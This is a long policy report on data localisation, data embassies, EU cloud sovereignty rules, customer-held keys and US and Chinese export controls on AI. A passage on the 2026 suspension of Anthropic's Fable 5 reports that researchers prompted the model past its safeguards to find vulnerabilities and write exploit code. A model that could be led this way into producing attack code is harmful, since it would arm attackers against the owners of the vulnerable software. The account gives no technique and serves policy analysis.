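By 10 March 2026, nine days after the first strikes, the UAE's central bank had sent banks short-term "no-objection certificates" that let them move some data to foreign data centres, according to Semafor. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* also describes a temporary authorisation, limited to certain cloud functions. Semafor had found no similar step by any other Gulf country at that point.

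The exception was sensible, but it came after the damage. Such an exception is far more useful if a bank gets it in advance and has already made the copy.

The UAE doesn't seem to be retreating from localisation in general. It is developing a sovereign cloud for its financial institutions, and Pinsent Masons expects that international firms will have to check how their global systems fit the country's localisation requirements.

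Agreements between neighbours can make data legally easier to transfer without making it much safer. Clyde & Co's *A new era for regional data flow* (2026) reports that three Gulf financial zones, in Qatar, Dubai and Abu Dhabi, had recognised one another's data protection rules by January 2026. A firm in the Dubai zone can therefore easily send personal data to the other two. But Abu Dhabi is in the same country as Dubai, and Qatar is nearby, so backups in the legally easiest places are exposed to the same war.

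### Ukraine moves its data abroad

Ukraine's rules used to keep public bodies' data on servers inside the country and out of the public cloud. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament passed a law on cloud services that would allow these bodies to use the public cloud. On 12 March, under martial law, the government expressly allowed state data to go to data centres abroad.

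Microsoft helped with the move and described it that June in its report *Defending Ukraine*. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre, but ministries had begun spreading their systems over data centres elsewhere in Europe, and the state kept working. Amazon also helped, partly by bringing in portable storage devices. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved about 4 petabytes to Amazon's cloud in less than 45 days, according to Amazon. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a year.

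Microsoft and Amazon both had an interest in telling this story because it advertises their clouds, but the order of events is hard to dispute. Ukraine had working buildings, friendly neighbours and a new legal basis at the same time, and it could have lost at least one of them if it had waited a few weeks.

A country that wants localisation in peacetime could write an emergency exception into the law beforehand. The law might let hospitals keep an encrypted backup abroad at all times, with the keys at home and a spare set in an embassy. Hospitals could decrypt the backup abroad only after the government declared an emergency.

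### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under an agreement that the host will not interfere with them. It lets a government keep a copy of its data abroad without giving the host legal power over it.

Estonia set up the first data embassy under a treaty it signed with Luxembourg in 2017. Its servers are in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state and hold copies of important registers, such as those for land and population. The 1961 international convention on diplomatic relations protects embassies and their archives, but it was not written with data centres in mind, so the two countries included similar protection in their treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure there. The site remains Luxembourg's territory, but Estonia continues to govern its data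 under Estonian law.

Saudi Arabia wants to turn this into a business. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment, with three kinds of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use, much like Estonia's.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government, whose law would apply there.
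- In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider would host customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign country, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that country's orders.

The virtual hub is the least like an embassy, because ordinary companies could use it. A Canadian hospital might rent a model in Riyadh and remain under Canadian law, at least formally. A Canadian regulator might not accept that, because a Saudi promise cannot change Canada's rules on sending patients' data abroad.

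France and the UAE also agreed in February 2025 to set up "virtual data embassies" to support AI and cloud services in both countries. This was a statement of intent, and an AI system would be harder to host than a register. Estonia owns its registers and can run them with its own staff. A government that wanted a leading closed model in its data embassy would usually need a foreign developer's weights, another company's chips and regular updates to both. The host country's promise does not bind those companies or the governments that can give them orders.

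The host country also cannot promise much about physical events. It can agree not to search the servers, but they still depend on its electricity, cables and firefighters. The host could break the agreement, too. Iran was obliged to protect the American embassy in Tehran when militants seized it in 1979. The International Court of Justice ruled for the United States in May 1980, but the hostages were not released until January 1981. Estonia runs less risk of a broken agreement with Luxembourg, a fellow member of the EU and NATO, than it would with most hosts.

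Bahrain passed its own version in 2018. Under that law, foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres can remain subject to the law of the customers' home country. This legal protection did not help customers whose only copy of their data was in Amazon's Bahrain region in 2026.

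## Rules on who owns, runs and holds the keys to the servers

Estonia can rely on its servers in Luxembourg largely because it governs them itself. A hospital that rents servers depends on a company to decide who can log in, which updates to install and how to answer a court order. Some governments therefore regulate the operator as well as the location, and the EU has some of the most detailed rules and proposals. These would affect which companies a public hospital in Lyon could rent a chatbot from, even if the chatbot ran in France.

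### Owners, staff, subsidiaries and updates

Limits on foreign ownership make it harder for a foreign parent company to give the operator orders. SecNumCloud, a security qualification awarded by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, requires the operator to have its head office in the EU. No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39%. These limits reduce the risk that an American parent could use its control of the operator to retrieve the hospital's logs. But even an operator with only French shareholders may face orders from foreign courts if it does business abroad, and it may depend on foreign software.

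Checking only shareholdings can also miss other kinds of influence. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law, would have auditors examine vetoes, rights to appoint directors, and commercial and financial ties as well.

Rules about staff address the risk that a support engineer opens a patient's record from another continent. If everyone with administrator rights works in the EU, no foreign police force can easily question them or seize their laptops, and the service does not stop when a foreign supplier recalls its experts. Local staff can still steal data or take bribes. Requiring them to be EU citizens also leaves fewer people who can repair a server at night.

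A foreign company can set up a separate European company with its own directors, staff and systems. The separation helps most when it is technical, so that engineers at the parent company have no working logins to the subsidiary's systems. Separation also gives the subsidiary a chance to refuse an improper request. But the parent still owns the subsidiary and can usually replace its directors, so an American judge might decide that the parent controls the data anyway.

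A software update is code written by the supplier that runs on the operator's machines, often with the power to read everything on them. A supplier could use one to copy data or switch the service off. Under local control, the operator can inspect, delay or refuse each update. This reduces both risks, but inspection takes time, and nobody can check millions of lines of code perfectly. If the supplier stops sending updates, the operator is left running software with known flaws that it may not be able to fix.

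### Keys that the customer holds

Customer-held keys reduce the need to trust the operator with stored files. A common arrangement uses two keys:

1. The cloud service encrypts a file with a data key.
2. The hospital's own key system encrypts that data key with a master key, which never leaves the hospital.
3. The service stores the encrypted file and the encrypted data key together.
4. To read the file, the service asks the hospital's system to decrypt the data key.
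5. The service keeps the readable data key in memory while it works.

If a foreign court orders the operator to hand over an old backup, the operator has only ciphertext, and the hospital can refuse the request at step 4. The hospital can also cut off an operator it no longer trusts.

Inference is different because the patient's notes have to be readable on the machine that runs the model, whoever holds the master key. A busy chatbot needs files decrypted all day, and the hospital's key system approves the requests automatically. The retrieval store is exposed for even longer because the software usually keeps a readable index of it in memory for fast searching. An operator under orders could copy the text while it is readable. Confidential computing can hide the text from the operator's software but protects less well against someone with physical access to the server.

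This complicates one of the Commission's criteria for cloud services, that only the customer should have effective control over cryptographic access to its data. A storage service can meet this criterion fairly literally. An AI service can meet it for stored files, but during inference it does so only to the extent that the special hardware works.

Holding the keys doesn't keep the chatbot running. The operator can still delete the files or switch off the servers, and if the hospital's key system fails, the chatbot loses access to its documents even though the data centre is working.

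### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for bids to supply cloud services to EU institutions and published the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a method for comparing the bids. The framework covers eight subjects, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, control of data and AI, daily operations, and the origin of hardware and software. Officials give the bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) in each subject.

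| Level | Who controls the service | Which law applies |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU companies, completely | Only non-EU law |
| SEAL-1 | Non-EU companies, completely | EU law, but hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | Non-EU companies, indirectly | EU law, enforceable |
| SEAL-3 | Mostly EU companies | EU law, enforceable |
| SEAL-4 | Only EU companies, with no critical foreign supplies | Only EU law |

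A bidder's overall level is the lowest level it reaches in any subject. Bidders that reach the minimum level then receive a weighted score. The supply chain counts for 20% of this score and legal exposure for only 10%, because the Commission considered that the tender already had strong legal safeguards. The minimum is important because a company with no marks for legal exposure and full marks everywhere else would still score 90%.

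The minimum for this tender was SEAL-2. According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service at that level keeps running if its foreign supplier cuts it off, but no longer gets updates or security patches. That would protect the Lyon hospital from a sudden shutdown, but its chatbot would become less secure every month, and the hospital would soon have to switch to another service.

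In April 2026, the Commission awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that three went to bidders at SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom that includes OVHcloud. The fourth went to a partnership led by Belgium's Proximus. This partnership reached SEAL-2 and uses services from S3NS, a joint venture of the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud.

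The Commission describes SEAL-3 services as immune from supply-chain disruption by parties outside the EU, which can be true of software and daily operations but not of new chips. In its guidance, the Commission acknowledges that SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. It also says there that SEAL-3 means complete insulation from non-EU law. This is hard to reconcile with the Ontario order against OVHcloud's French parent, although Post Telecom leads the contract and may hold the data in a way that keeps it beyond the reach of a Canadian court.

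The framework is a purchasing tool and applies only to tenders that adopt it. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) encourages other public bodies and companies to use it. They would need some expertise of their own, because the method relies on bidders' declarations about themselves, which the Commission found took considerable effort to check.

### SecNumCloud and the stalled European certificate

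SecNumCloud has existed since 2016, and its ownership limits date from the 2022 version. Providers choose whether to apply for it. A French law of 2024 requires state bodies that store particularly sensitive data with a private cloud company to protect it from foreign governments. SecNumCloud is the usual way to show that the data is protected.

S3NS obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025 for a service built on Google's technology, but four months later the bid that relied on S3NS reached only SEAL-2. These results are compatible because SecNumCloud mainly covers whether a foreign government can get at the data, while the Commission's method also counts dependence on Google's software. Google's limited stake and lack of access help protect the data, but local ownership does not remove the dependence on its software.

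The EU has tried for years to agree on its own certificate, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). France wanted the highest level to require protection from foreign law, as SecNumCloud does. Other governments, including the Dutch, feared this would shut out American companies, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) traces the dispute to the existing Cybersecurity Act, under which certificates cover only technical risks.

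Supporters of the French position argue that a technically excellent service is still insecure if a foreign court can order it to hand over its files. Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, from a digital security industry group, calls for a "High+" level with non-technical requirements. Opponents argue that a cybersecurity certificate should show buyers how well a company keeps intruders out, and that its meaning becomes unclear if a well-defended American service fails because of its owner's nationality. The second argument seems better for labelling, provided that buyers get separate information about ownership.

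The revised Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026, would keep sovereignty out of certification, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* says that this law and the Cloud and AI Development Act are meant to address the gaps, and that work on the EUCS is expected to resume. As of June 2026, the EU had not adopted the scheme.

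### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Act on 3 June 2026. It would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four levels, whose numbers do not match the SEAL levels.

| Level | Main requirements | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, servers and data in the EU | The provider's own declaration |
| 2 | Staff and support in the EU too; a foreign owner must be unable to get customer data or disrupt the service | Independent audit |
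| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | Independent audit |
| 4 | No foreign control over the design and maintenance of the software either | Independent audit |

From level 2 upwards, customers' data could not be used to train AI systems run by foreign companies. The provider would need a full list of its software components, source-code audits of security-relevant foreign ones, and a plan for replacing them. Until the EUCS exists, national schemes such as SecNumCloud would supply the required cybersecurity certificate.

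Level 2 also requires European companies' subsidiaries abroad to be legally and technically separate from the parent. In the OVHcloud case, this separation would weaken the claim that the Canadian subsidiary controlled the French company's records, but it would not address the judge's other finding, that the parent itself was present in Canada through its business there.

Before a foreign-owned company could reach level 3, the European Commission would have to approve its home country. That country would need an EU data protection approval, open markets for European cloud companies, and no power to make the provider cut off customers or apply sanctions that European law does not accept. The United States has the data protection approval but would have great difficulty meeting the other conditions. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance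 Tiers* quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, saying the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach".

Governments would have to decide which level each important public activity needs. A public hospital in Lyon might well need level 2 or higher, because health is one of the sectors governments must assess. Less critical bodies would use level 1. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* reports the Commission's working assumption that about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would be at level 1. According to the other Mondaq article, 1% of public services need level 4. Most of the market would therefore stay open to American companies.

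At level 4, the hospital might lose access to the best closed models. If an auditor counts the model as software, a model that an American company designs and updates would not meet the requirements. A model with published weights is harder to classify because its developer controls future versions but not the copy the hospital already has.

Level 4 would also require sensitive data to stay in the EU without exception. The audit rules count encrypted data too, so a hospital could not keep even an encrypted backup outside the EU. This restriction matters less than it did in Bahrain, because the EU is large enough to keep backups far apart, but a small member state near a war might still want a copy on another continent.

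The Act is not yet law. Parliament's two lead members presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The country where a provider is based would decide whether it qualified for a label, though other countries could object and the Commission would settle disputes. The two members warned that companies could seek the label wherever it was easiest to get, and they want common standards and accredited auditors. Parliament provisionally plans a committee vote in mid-March 2027 and a full vote in April. It must then agree on a text with the national governments, and most of the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

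### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

Companies use the phrase "sovereign cloud" for different arrangements. An American provider may run a separate cloud in Europe, as Amazon has done in Germany since January 2026 through German companies that it owns. A European company may run a cloud on licensed American technology, as S3NS does, or on technology it develops itself, as STACKIT does.

| | US provider's European cloud | Local company with US technology | Fully local operator |
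|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be ordered to disclose data? | The European subsidiary, and possibly its US parent | The local company; the US supplier only if it can get at the data | The operator, including by courts in other countries where it does business |
| Who can stop updates? | The US parent | The US supplier | The operator for its own software; outside suppliers for the rest |
| Whose chips? | Mostly US designs | Mostly US designs | Mostly US designs |

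Moving from the first arrangement to the second mainly improves protection from foreign orders. If S3NS runs the servers and Google has no login, an American warrant served on Google should yield little data. Moving to the third mainly improves reliability, because the people who write the software and the people who run it work in the same organization, or at least under the same law.

None of the three does much about chips. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI. The proposed Act's four levels do not consider where hardware comes from, although buyers would give some credit for European equipment when comparing bids. This omission is realistic, since a strict rule would leave almost nobody able to offer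 AI services. Chips already in a data centre normally keep working if new deliveries stop, so a cutoff would first affect expansion and repairs.

The Lyon hospital's choice also depends on which model it wants. An American model may be available only on an American company's cloud. If the developer rents the model out through a European operator, the operator has to protect a copy of the weights, and the developer can still end the agreement.

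### An open model on the hospital's own machines

The hospital could avoid relying on either the cloud operator or the developer by downloading a model with published weights and running it in its own building. No company elsewhere would hold the patients' notes, so a foreign court could not easily order anyone to hand them over. The developer could not withdraw the model or suddenly change it. The hospital could also disconnect the server from the internet. Even a maliciously trained model would then have no direct way to send notes out, though it could still give bad advice.

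The proposed Act's four levels apply to cloud services that public bodies buy, so such a hospital would apparently fall outside them. It could run a Chinese model on American chips in its basement without meeting the requirements of any level, and in practice it might have more control over its data than a customer of a level 3 cloud.

The hospital would still depend on others. The GPUs usually need the chipmaker's own driver software, which the hospital cannot rewrite. The programs that run the model need security fixes, often from volunteers and companies abroad. A developer that has published one model may keep the next one closed, and the hospital's model would then still work but gradually fall behind newer ones.

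The best open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap matters less for some kinds of work. A hospital that mainly wants summaries of patients' notes may not need the strongest model available.

The gap may be wider in practice because the best open models are large. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights alone take up 1,000 gigabytes, so with GPUs that hold 192 gigabytes each, the hospital needs

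1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2, or six GPUs,

before it allows any memory for the doctors' questions. It needs as many again for a standby. A hospital that can afford only two GPUs would have to use a much smaller or heavily compressed model, which would probably give worse answers than the best open ones. General benchmarks also reveal little about French discharge letters, so the hospital should test the model it can actually run.

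### Cost, competition and security expertise

The most immediate objection to these rules is cost. Moving a hospital's systems to another cloud means rewriting software, copying data, retraining staff and paying for two services during the change. In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality reviewer, gave a negative second opinion on the assessment behind the law. It let the work proceed after reviewing a version submitted on 30 April 2026, but asked the Commission to include migration costs in its summary of costs and benefits.

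The proposal partly addresses this by exempting a public body that wants to buy an unrecognised service if the alternative would be disproportionately expensive or if no suitable alternative exists. The exemption is sensible for a small hospital, but a generous reading could make the levels optional for any public body that objects to the price. If an assessment requires a move, the hospital would have at most 12 months, which is short for a system that doctors use every day.

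Critics also argue that the rules restrict competition and leave buyers with weaker AI. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* raises the possibility that institutions will end up with certified providers that cannot support serious AI work. The Commission replies that competition is already poor because three foreign companies dominate the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Public contracts could help some European providers grow. According to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*, the Dutch government has signed a framework agreement with STACKIT, and Denmark's state railway included sovereignty requirements in a recent purchase.

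The Commission's tender shows that several European companies can supply good general cloud services. It is much weaker evidence that they can supply AI, because running a leading model for thousands of doctors requires many scarce GPUs and, for closed models, the developer's consent. A hospital could reasonably keep its records with a local operator and still rent a foreign model for tasks that involve no patient data.

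Foreign governments may also retaliate. In late November 2026 the EU dropped a plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity threats, as Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* reports. China had objected strongly, and the EU feared trade reprisals. The EU can still exclude suppliers case by case. Rules that apply the same tests to every foreign owner are easier to defend than a list of countries, but they would mostly affect American companies.

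The objection about security expertise is the most serious for patients. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ far more security specialists than a regional cloud company can. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed over three months to fix critical flaws in their most important systems, and 43% had gone a full year without a security assessment. Attackers usually start exploiting a flaw within days of it becoming public, and sometimes within minutes.

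The survey covered IT service providers in general, so it does not show that the companies at SEAL-3 are slow. The proposed Act would also require an independent audit and a security certificate from level 2 upwards. But an annual audit does not ensure that urgent patches are installed promptly outside working hours, and requiring local staff to inspect every foreign update could lengthen the delay. The operator needs a fast procedure for urgent fixes, even if that sometimes means installing code it has not fully checked.

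American orders for European organisations' data appear to be rare, so an ordinary hospital is probably at greater risk from criminals who exploit old software flaws. It should therefore ask how quickly a local operator applies patches before asking who owns the operator. A defence ministry might reasonably ask about ownership first, because foreign governments have much more reason to want its data and it can pay for its own good security staff.

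## Export controls and sanctions that cut off access

Governments use export controls to keep technology from certain people or countries, and sanctions to stop companies from dealing with particular people or organisations. Either can end a customer's access to an AI tool while every server keeps working. For example, a hospital in Lyon that rents an American model from a European operator could lose it overnight because of a letter from the US government, even if the operator guards its building well and patches its software quickly.

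An export control order can protect a model from misuse but also make access to it unreliable. If a government requires a company to get a licence before serving foreign users, foreign doctors lose lawful access along with foreign attackers until the company has one. If the company cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones, it may have to refuse everybody.

### What counts as an export

Under American law, sending or taking something out of the United States is an export, so a developer that copies a model's weights from Virginia to a server in Ireland exports them. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, also recognise a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines this as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The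 law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a model's weights are controlled and a Japanese engineer on a temporary visa opens the file in San Francisco, the developer has exported the weights to Japan, even though the file never left the office. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign.

Remote access means using a chip or a model over a network without receiving it. For example, a company can rent computing power in a distant data centre, or a doctor can send questions to a model that runs there. For years BIS told companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In 2026 the American government departed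 from this position twice, first for a model and then for chips.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was offered only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

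The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

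On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access two of its AI models. Anthropic's own foreign employees were not exempt. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that it was the first export control to target specific AI models.

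Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

The company did not simply guess users' nationality because even a small error rate would affect many people. In a hypothetical case with 100 million users, inferring nationality from billing details with 99% accuracy would misclassify a million of them, and each foreigner let through could be a breach of the order.

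On 26 June the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. A second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. The controls on Fable stayed in place, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, since officials can approve a hundred named organisations but not the general public.

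Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on its own services, but it promised only to re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". A hospital that bought the model through one of those clouds may have waited longer. Mythos was still limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad.

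Fable was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a programmer could get an answer from this older model to a question that Fable would have answered on 11 June.

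### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to his account, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and the result could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

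Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order at a congressional hearing, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the expertise for such assessments was elsewhere in the Commerce Department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the interdepartmental review that applies to export licences, and said the law did not require it.

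In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It also argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so.

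Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order denied foreign attackers little that they could not get from other models, at least one of which was made by a company outside American control. But Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials may also have worried that a technique that worked on easy targets would work on harder ones. Still, they lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique and promised closer cooperation, which suggests that they did not consider the model itself too dangerous for foreigners to use.

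The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review notes that one provision the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses in only certain countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The larger problem is whether answering a question counts as releasing technology. A user of Fable sees text, not the weights or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

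The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If enough answers let a rival copy some of the model's abilities, access begins to resemble a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out finished software programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct their source code with great effort. Rozenshtein suggests that particular answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That theory would support controlling those answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking a request to summarise a discharge letter.

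Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended, arguing that no existing law gave the department this power. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The bill had not become law as of November.

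### Why a server in Canada would not have helped

The order's test was the user's nationality, so a Canadian doctor in Toronto counted as a foreign national whether the model ran in Toronto or Virginia. The table shows how the order's wording applies to a few cases.

| User | Where the model runs | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian doctor in Toronto | Virginia | Yes |
| Canadian doctor in Toronto | Toronto | Yes |
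| Canadian doctor in Boston on a temporary visa | Virginia | Yes |
| American doctor in Toronto | Virginia | Apparently not |
| American doctor in Boston | Virginia | No |

All five lost access because Anthropic could not separate them. In the third case, the doctor, the model and the company are all in the United States. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a deemed export can happen in this situation, even though nothing crosses a border.

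Hosting the model in Canada could have weakened the hospital's legal position. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Sending a copy to Toronto would have been an export in the ordinary sense, so the government would not have needed the disputed argument about remote access.

In Computer Weekly's *Why legal control beats location in data sovereignty*, Jake Madders, a director of the hosting company Hyve, similarly argues that customers should ask who has legal power over their provider. He favours a locally owned host, but that would not have kept Fable running either, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. An open model already on the hospital's own machines would have kept working.

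Many Europeans saw the episode as proof that Washington could switch off their AI whenever it liked, but Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it may have reflected a real security concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which mostly supports Christakis about the motive. For the Lyon hospital, the motive matters only as a guide to how often this might happen again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary review process, so another such order is quite possible.

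### Controls on weights and on rented chips

The United States once planned a control on weights that depended much more on location. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 foreign destinations, including Canada, France and Japan, for which BIS would normally approve a licence. BIS would normally refuse licences for other destinations, so a developer could probably have put a copy of the weights in Toronto but not in Abu Dhabi. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

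BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, in the same document that introduced a new chip control. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly to meet this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. BIS had already confirmed in guidance in May that its restrictions on buying chips apply to a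 Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

BIS measures the computing power in units of "total processing performance", which combine a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The threshold is 12 million. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI data centres use, scores 15,832, so the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, or 758 chips.

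It takes only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a contract between two buildings.

Earlier controls focused mainly on the sale of chips, but this rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts renting out more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for that change, even if the chips arrived years ago. Centres that were already doing this when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Suppliers have to collect information about their customers' customers, including who owns them, and BIS treats a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule therefore relies on paperwork rather than technical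 checks of where each chip is.

Location still matters because the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, whose chips have never been exported. By its wording, a Chinese company could rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without a licence, while somebody would need one if the chips were in Malaysia. That looks odd if the aim is to deny China computing power, though American authorities can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and order its operator to stop.

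WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this, because the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act. BIS maintains that part of the restriction is not new, and that a 2023 rule already required a licence to send chips to a data centre that would use more than half its computing power for a Chinese company. Companies that relied on the bureau's older advice about cloud services may find that interpretation hard to accept.

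The rule would not target a hospital in Kuala Lumpur, but it could still affect it. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian operator may therefore wait longer for new GPUs than an American competitor in Malaysia. A hospital that chooses a local operator to depend less on the United States would be relying on one whose chip supply the rule makes less certain.

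### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), deploying a covered model overseas would count as exporting it. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep the technology safe and controllable and to prevent attacks on infrastructure and government systems.

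ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any of which would bring a model's weights and private source code under control:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October;
- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached, among them Kimi K3;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

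The last of these is vague because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. A developer could need a licence for its model after one testing company changed its method.

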